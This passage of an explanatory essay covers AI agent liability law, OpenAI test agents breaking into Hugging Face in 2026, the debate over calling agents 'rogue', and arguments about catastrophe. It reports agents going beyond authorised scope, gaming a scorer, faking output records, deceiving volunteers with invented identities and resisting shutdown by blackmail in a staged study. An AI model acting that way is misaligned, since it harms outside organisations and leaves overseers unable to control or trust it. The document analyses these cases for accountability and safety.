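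Someone also has to be able to stop an agent once it has started. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. With agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to do so, while with economic harms in general they mostly lacked the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even a working off-switch needs someone willing to use it. MJ Rathbun's operator had a way to stop the agent, and Perez describes a man caught in an escalator in Massachusetts while riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button.

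### What the law says in late 2026

The case people cite most often, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is about a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused him the discount. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

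The decision is good evidence that a company can't easily blame its software, but people sometimes overstate what it settles. It doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt was a customer relying on the airline's own website, whereas the companion in the refund case has no contract with the company that sold the agent and may never have heard of it.

No country has a complete set of rules for such cases, and Mohanty says it is unsettled how liability is divided among the companies behind an agent. In the United States, people harmed by an agent mostly have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence, defective products and contracts. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have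 foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. Perez notes that state AI laws mostly impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and that Congress has not given anyone clear power to halt an agent.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the companion could not use it to recover her $600. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Antena 3 reports that Britain's data protection regulator is preparing guidance on how existing privacy law applies to agents.

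### Do agents open a gap?

Some lawyers think existing law can handle AI agents. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts can ask whether the people and companies using an AI system took reasonable care, as they already do with other risky activities, without having to work out what the system intended. Chan and colleagues' comparison with an employer who hires carelessly supports the same view, since the law has dealt with unpredictable employees for centuries.

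The opposing view dates back to at least 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in machines that learn. It seems fair to hold people responsible only for what they could have predicted and controlled, and the makers and operators of such machines may be unable to do either. Kolt (2025) makes a related point about law in *Governing AI Agents*. A person who hires a human agent can watch the agent's work, offer rewards and threaten to sue. These methods may fail with software that acts too fast to watch and has no money or reputation of its own.

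Matthias's argument is less convincing than it sounds when applied to the refund agent. The deployer could not predict this particular login, but it could predict that an agent with access to a full inbox and no limits on its actions would sometimes use a password it shouldn't. Negligence law usually requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not each step that leads to it. Published reports of agents going beyond their instructions also make later companies' claims of surprise harder to believe.

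Proof and cost are bigger obstacles. The companion has to discover that an agent was involved, obtain its logs from a company she has never dealt with, and show what a careful company would have done differently. A lawyer would cost more than the $600 at stake. Shambaugh had a more basic problem. Defamation law already covers false and damaging claims about a named person, but he had nobody to sue. He therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that platforms must enforce. Such rules would have helped him if the operator had obeyed them. They would also make it harder for people to stay anonymous online, since a website can't easily tell which accounts belong to agents without checking everyone.

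The gap in responsibility is widest where no single action is wrongful. If 2,000 agents each file a legitimate claim and overwhelm an airline's refund desk, the passengers at the back of the queue are worse off, but no user, deployer or developer has done anything a court would punish. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high raise a similar problem, because American competition law generally requires proof of an agreement between the companies. Suing somebody afterwards won't fix either problem, so someone has to set limits in advance. The airline can limit how many claims it accepts from each customer, and lawmakers can restrict how companies use pricing software.

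## The 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own agents and the dispute over the word "rogue"

On July 16, 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was running the agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

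People soon described these agents, and others, as "rogue". The word can mean that a machine has a will of its own, that it has acted outside its authorised scope, or that it has escaped human control for a time. There is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents exceeded their scope and that nobody controlled them for several days, but very little evidence that they had a will of their own.

### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

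Most of the detailed evidence comes from two investigations published on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own findings, and a longer technical report gives the details. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI risk.

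The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI wanted each agent to hack only the program it was given. METR found that the instructions clearly allowed only the specified flaw and warned agents that any other route would count as a failure.

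Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

Many of the tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the intended flaw can't be used to break in. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

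### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents installed software from a shared internal store. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store, and other agents replied. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

The agents divided up the work, with one handing out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The agents also reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the shared store. On July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet, and the next day agents began using flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR estimates that 95% ran on an internal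 research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they had already found a method of producing the correct answer, or flag, for any task within four hours. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw.

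OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

METR's conclusion about motive depends on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself before acting. METR had a language model classify this text for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the language model picked one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They support the claim that the scorer was the main motive, but not the claim that the agents had no interest in stealing answers.

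The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The roughly 1,300 records were so long that the investigators needed GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that same model had joined the attack. METR didn't catch it lying, but warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

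### Whether the agents recognised the limits

On July 29, an early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's later evidence contradicts the suggestion about cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that it was going beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR found that such doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

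A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that described the activity on the message board as "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another of OpenAI's own agents.

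No agent tried to alert a person, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had nobody to tell, without looking for a way to contact anyone.

### The damage and the missed warnings

OpenAI's technical report gives the most complete list of the damage. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process data sets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one of the machines running those workers. They obtained internal credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data to public pages. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

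Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though METR suspects that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

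OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | After a security alert, staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decide they needn't stop it |
| July 5 | Staff discover that the shared store has an unauthorised administrator, and take it offline |
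| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt store |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

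Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some warning signs and failing to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. But according to its technical report, the staff who responded on June 27 had already identified the board.

OpenAI also had software that monitors chains of thought, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because after studying the incident OpenAI made the software better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

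### Other systems that agents entered

The attack also involved outside organisations other than Hugging Face. The agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the attack. They also used a leaked credential to store files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

Other cases came to light over the summer. Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. It also quotes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government-funded body that tests advanced models, about an agent that approached real people during a security test. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according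 to the news agency Anadolu.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | Real effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests since April | Anthropic's security tests | Breaches at three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anadolu |
| May 26 | OpenAI training run | Agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create pages and a relay on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| May | German-language wiki | OpenAI's agents posted messages there and impersonated an administrator | Techdirt |
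| July 9 to 13 | OpenAI's security tests | Agents took over a Modal customer's application and used an account at Organization 1 | OpenAI |
| July 11 to 13 | OpenAI's security tests | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security tests | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | OpenAI |
| Public by September | AI Security Institute's security test | An agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project | Techdirt |

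The agent in the Institute's case did less technical damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it was more deceptive towards people. It researched the project's volunteers and used several invented identities to win one volunteer's approval for its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to bystanders who had not agreed to take part in a test, to persuade them or their AI tools to run malicious code. The Institute said it had never seen an agent target real people in this way.

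All the cases in the table come from tests or training, where developers often remove safeguards on purpose, so the table is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will break into something. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products, it found that attempts to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Agents also exceed their instructions in everyday work, as when one deleted PocketOS's database, but that agent damaged the systems of the company using it rather than an outsider's.

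### Three meanings of "rogue"

The Hugging Face case provides little support for calling the agents "rogue" if the word means having a will of their own. Their main goal was to get a passing score on the test, and OpenAI had given them that goal.

Some of their behaviour is harder to explain this way. Agents spent time on problems that had nothing to do with their tasks, and some ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Nobody had asked them to help one another, and doing so reduced their chances of passing. OpenAI says it trains models to work in teams on shared tasks, and that they carried this habit into settings where it hadn't allowed teamwork. It found that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. METR didn't investigate the training, so this explanation comes only from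 OpenAI. The explanation makes it unnecessary to assume that the agents had a will, though it doesn't prove they had none, because human desires have causes too.

If "rogue" means acting outside authorised scope, the word fits the Hugging Face case. The agents were given one target and one method, and they acknowledged in writing that attacking Hugging Face was outside both. The word also fits the agent that tried to trick volunteers and the agents that posed as the wiki's administrator. It is less clear whether it fits Anthropic's cases, because an agent in a misconfigured test may attack a real system that the developer mistakenly included in the exercise.

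A case involving Australian health data shows why this meaning depends on the facts of each incident. In *AI risks are real, but they're not what you think*, an opinion article for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Karu writes that the agent may have found an unexpected way to reach public data, or it may have used a security flaw to reach confidential data. If the data was already public, the agent might not have crossed any boundary.

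The last meaning, escaping human control for a time, fits the Hugging Face case if control requires people to know what an agent is doing. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on July 8, and the company didn't begin stopping the tests until July 19. By then Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own network.

There is no sign that the agents resisted being switched off. OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, though this took some time. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. This is a much milder loss of control than if people knew about an agent and couldn't stop it.

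Control also depends on accurate records. METR found faked output in about 7% of the records it examined, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, and the agents rarely wrote about deceiving people. But the fakes could also mislead an investigator who read the records later.

| Case | A will of its own | Outside authorised scope | Outside human control for a time |
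|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Little evidence | Yes | Yes, for about 11 days |
| German-language wiki | No evidence | Yes | Unclear, because it isn't known when OpenAI noticed |
| AI Security Institute's test | No evidence | Yes | Yes, until a security alert |
| Anthropic's tests | No evidence | Depends on what the tests allowed | Unclear |
| Australian health data | No evidence | Depends on whether the data was public | Unclear |

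### The case against the word

Moody objects to "rogue" because it gives software human traits. He thinks the word is good for clickbait but hides many important issues. He still calls the impersonation on the wiki worrying and points out that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it.

Karu objects more strongly. He argues that the agents are automated applications that people built for a purpose and gave inadequate instructions and limits, not rogue agents roaming around and breaking into systems of their own accord. Before blaming the software, he says, people should examine whether the task was too broad and whether the security, monitoring and reporting were inadequate.

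Three of these four failings fit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI's security relied on a shared store with flaws the company didn't know about. Its monitoring software wasn't running on the tests. As for reporting, staff who had seen warning signs in May and June didn't get the tests stopped. OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism and acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

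Karu's remaining point, about vague instructions, fits the case less well. METR found the instructions clear about which flaw the agents could use, so more precise instructions might not have helped. The bigger problem, still the result of a human choice, was that OpenAI had given impossible tasks to models it had trained to be persistent, and had not taught them well enough to stop and report that a task was broken. It now plans to reward them for doing so.

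Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher, makes a milder version of the argument in The New Indian Express. In his example, a company asks an agent to reduce its computing costs, and the agent shuts down systems the company needs. The agent doesn't understand its limits, but it isn't rebelling. He therefore recommends bounded autonomy, which means restricting what agents can reach, change or run, and testing them widely before giving them more authority.

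This describes many everyday accidents, but misunderstanding doesn't explain July's break-in very well, because many of the agents stated the limit correctly and went past it anyway. Better explanations of the rules probably wouldn't have stopped those agents, but the restrictions Vaidhyanathan recommends might have, if they had held.

### The reply: a control problem whatever the machine's inner state

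People can keep using the word "rogue" without believing that agents have desires. When people call a train a runaway, they mean only that it is moving, nobody is controlling it and it could hit someone. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it describes the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

Karu compares blaming an agent to blaming a hammer that falls off scaffolding and hits someone on the head, when whoever left it there is responsible. The comparison works for responsibility but is less useful for prevention, because a hammer stays put once someone moves it away from the edge. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared store on July 6 and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, agents found another way onto the internet within two days.

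Karu recognises part of this difference. He writes that a person throwing a ball for a Labrador can be fairly sure the dog won't trample a child to fetch it, but that an AI agent might take a step just as absurd or dangerous. Such steps are hard to rule out in advance because people don't expect them. Saying that somebody should have set the right limits is therefore not enough, because developers also need to notice when an agent is getting around those limits and be able to stop it.

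Nobody at OpenAI ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company had unknowingly rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during the training run. The company was therefore partly responsible for the agents' tendency to cheat as well as for the weak sandbox.

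Both sides can accept these facts. They disagree more about how much safety better human choices can provide. Karu's side can point out that the agents would have been far less likely to attack outside systems if OpenAI had given them the safeguards it already used in its products. The other side can point to the rebuilt store, where competent people fixed the flaws they had found and the agents found more. OpenAI is acting as if both are right, improving its sandboxes while planning for some of them to fail.

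### How the word shifts blame and remedies

The same events can sound like the fault of a machine ("A rogue agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face") or of a company ("OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that somebody had taken over its software store"). Both descriptions are roughly accurate, but only the second prompts readers to ask who approved the restart.

Organisations involved in an incident have reasons to prefer one description of it. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Reuters that a customer had left an access point open to anyone and that "the rogue agent" had used it. Bubna was defending his company's platform, and OpenAI agreed in its report that the platform itself wasn't compromised. But he mentioned only the careless customer and the rogue agent, not the company running it.

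OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. That description may well be justified, because other developers' models will probably soon have similar abilities, but it also makes one company's failure sound like a problem for the whole industry. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His statement clears OpenAI of planning the attack but leaves open whether the company was careless.

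Patrick McGee (2026) uses much more alarming language in *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’*, warning that an agent may soon find a human in the way of its task, eliminate that person and carry on. He acknowledges that "death by AI" isn't really happening, apart from military uses and suicides that chatbots may have made more likely. Readers who picture the danger this way are likely to want to change the agents' goals or stop building them, and may pay less attention to routine measures, such as deciding who answers security alerts at weekends.

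Willison files the incident under "accidental-cyberattacks" on his blog. The label conveys the seriousness of an attack without implying that anyone intended it. It also suggests the need for an investigation independent of the company responsible, which people usually expect after a serious accident. METR has called for such investigations, according to The Decoder, to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question.

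People who blame humans rather than machines can still disagree about regulation. Karu doubts that new rules on developing AI would have much effect, because developers could continue in secret. He thinks rules on using AI would restrain only those who already want to obey the law. Someone else could agree with him that people are responsible and conclude that governments should require companies to monitor their tests and report break-ins quickly.

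One of OpenAI's reforms addresses a decision made on June 27, when the staff on call saw agents misusing the shared store and decided they didn't have to stop the test. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

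## Whether today's agent failures are evidence of a coming catastrophe

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the break-in at Hugging Face should not be dismissed, even though it injured nobody and did little economic damage. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

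To treat today's failures as evidence of a coming catastrophe, a person has to accept four premises:

1. Agents already exceed the limits people set for them.
2. Whatever causes this will persist as agents become more capable.
3. Safeguards will not improve fast enough to contain them.
4. More capable agents could do irreversible harm.

### Will more capable agents behave the same way?

Agents do exceed their limits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though many of them had written that the attack was outside their task. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Daryl Flack, a partner at Avella Security, warns against "confusing demonstrations under controlled conditions" with evidence that AI systems are about to escape human control at scale. His warning is fair for most tests, but the break-in was more than a demonstration, because Hugging Face is a real company and OpenAI had lost control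 of the conditions.

Amodei's argument assumes that agents become more capable while staying as misaligned as they are now. Whether this is realistic depends on why agents misbehave. Some failures come from a lack of ability, as when the agent at PocketOS wrongly guessed that its command would affect only a test system. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes like that. Other failures come from what developers reward in training. If a model has learned that getting around an obstacle earns a high score, greater ability will help it get around more obstacles.

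Newer models broke fewer rules in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests, but a newer OpenAI model also found a way out of a sandbox that had contained its predecessors. Violations may be becoming rarer but more serious.

Developers can also change what they reward. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks slowing down to allow an extra year or two of research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. So he doesn't believe the cause has to persist, but he worries that companies will build much more capable agents before they have fixed the problem.

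A company may also struggle to tell whether it has removed a bad tendency or only taught the model to hide it. ITPro reports that OpenAI scrapped plans for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become harder to monitor. If new models keep getting harder to monitor, a fall in the violations developers detect will be weaker evidence that agents are behaving better.

### What staged tests can prove

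Researchers can't test future agents, so they put existing models in situations that might bring out dangerous behaviour. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it.

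In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, the models almost never misbehaved. Explicit instructions against such behaviour cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

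The obvious criticism is that Anthropic wrote a scenario in which blackmail was the natural next step. Anthropic acknowledged much of this, saying that it had left the models few options besides failing or doing harm, and that it had placed the important facts so close together that the models may have taken them as a cue to use them. It also said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming" more broadly, comparing it to the 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They want clearer hypotheses, better control conditions and less talk of what models intend.

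Anthropic included control conditions and presented the work as a stress test, meant to find failures before they hurt anyone. It also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only role-playing in an obvious fiction. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic couldn't randomly assign the model's beliefs, and a model's statements may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The gap also suggests that a model that recognises tests could look safer than it is.

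A few runs of a staged scenario are enough to prove that a model's training has not ruled out a kind of behaviour, but they can't show how often the behaviour will happen in an ordinary office, where an agent rarely finds both a threat to its existence and material for blackmail in the same inbox. The Hugging Face incident is useful because nobody staged it. The agents knowingly broke a rule to reach a goal, as the models in Anthropic's tests had done. But they were trying to pass a test, and there was no sign that they resisted being switched off, so the incident supports only part of what people fear from the blackmail scenario.

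### Could safeguards keep up?

If AI improves slowly, developers will have years to apply what they learn from each incident. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how they could lose that time if AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster still. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the point at which years of progress take months or less. Alan Chan, who was also first author of the 2023 paper on the harms of increasingly agentic systems, wrote it with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

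By Anthropic's own measurements, AI was already completing 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

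A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Economists measure this effect with a number called *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same computers run more automated researchers. If *r* is below 1, each improvement adds too little research effort to keep up the pace, and progress slows. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

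This calculation assumes no other bottleneck, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether they have to. A training run can also take three months or more, however many researchers there are. According to the paper, the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, and the newest systems still fail some debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. The paper makes a good case for taking the possibility of an explosion seriously, but a much weaker one for expecting it by a particular date.

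Very fast progress wouldn't outpace every safeguard, because AI can help with defence too. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are mostly software. They are more worried about biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. They also expect human oversight to weaken as people do less of the research, because people will have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then corrupt its successor's training without anyone noticing.

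In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs two weeks before the attack and let the tests continue, so slow human decisions mattered at least as much as the machines' speed.

Amodei wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to improve how AI companies operate, how they align and test their models, and how well they understand the models' inner workings. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. An agreed slowdown might protect its lead. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it isn't evidence about whether safeguards will keep up.

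### From costly harm to irreversible harm

The botnet that Amodei describes would be a catastrophe by the 2025 expert survey's standard, which set the financial threshold at $100 billion, but humanity would recover from it. To do irreversible harm, agents would probably have to keep operating while people tried to stop them.

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion article, argues that people could usually stop AI agents by cutting the power, the cooling or the network. AI also depends on specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, so a system that destroyed human industry would destroy what it needs to run. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz (2026) likewise write that companies can simply shut off rogue systems today, though some experts worry that future ones will resist.

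A botnet of AI agents would be harder to switch off than a machine in your own building, because it would run on other people's computers, possibly millions of them, and the owners might not know. But most home computers couldn't run the largest AI models, so the agents might rely on a much smaller number of powerful machines in data centres. The operators could shut those machines down if they knew which ones to look for. Whether agents could persist therefore depends a good deal on how well they could hide and how small a capable model can become.

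Extinction would require much more than persistence. A RAND team, writing in Scientific American, concluded that an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over physical systems such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team also thought that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident.

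Mark Molyneux, a technology executive at the software company Commvault, makes a similar point about physical barriers in ITPro, saying that an agent can't simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon. This is true, but many such barriers depend on people, who can be fooled. In the AI Security Institute's test, an agent used invented identities to win a volunteer's approval for its code. Fooling someone in charge of a weapon is the same kind of problem, though it would be far harder.

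Experts disagree widely about how close a catastrophe is. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz, "We are very far away," and said he worries much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory. These are informed judgements, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

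### The objection that too many things would have to happen

Some people doubt that AI agents will cause human extinction because it seems to require a long chain of events. Suppose an agent would have to escape from its test environment, avoid detection, find enough computing power to keep running, gain control of something that could kill people on a vast scale, and defeat human efforts to stop it. If these five events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%.

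The answer is very sensitive to the estimate for each link, and it also depends on how many links someone chooses to describe. Twenty links at 90% each give only 12%, so a writer can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing the story into enough steps without raising the estimates to match.

A bigger problem is that the links are unlikely to be independent. An agent clever enough to escape is more likely to be good at hiding. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, agents are very capable and defences are poor, so each link has a 90% chance of happening. In the other half, each has a 10% chance. Each link still has a 50% chance on average, but the whole chain now has about a 30% chance.

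An agent's escape and period in hiding might also make each later step towards catastrophe much less likely, if they frighten people into improving their defences.

| Assumption about the five links | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance, independently | 3% |
| Each has a 90% chance, independently | 59% |
| All have a 90% chance in half of futures and a 10% chance in the other half | 30% |
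| The first two have a 50% chance, but alarm then cuts the others to 20% each | 0.2% |

The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. With ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is just over a quarter. Real routes would overlap, since most probably begin with people losing control of a capable system. The total would therefore be lower, but still higher than the figure for any single route.

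The same arithmetic can show how much an incident should change someone's mind. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get out of a test environment. Someone who had given that link a 50% chance should now double their estimate for the chain, from 3% to 6% if the links are independent, or from 30% to 59% in the example with two kinds of future. Someone who had given it a 90% chance should raise their estimate by only about a ninth. The break-in should therefore matter most to people who thought agents couldn't do this, and less to those who had predicted it for years, even if they now feel more certain.

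People can change these probabilities by how they build and govern AI, which is why Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. Somebody could also stop the chain at any link. The objection is a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because even a 3% chance of extinction would be a very large risk by the standards people apply to aircraft or nuclear plants.

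### How smaller harms could add up

A catastrophe might also come without any single decisive event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, in which an AI system causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative ones, in which less severe harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge and worsen one another until they set off an irreversible collapse.

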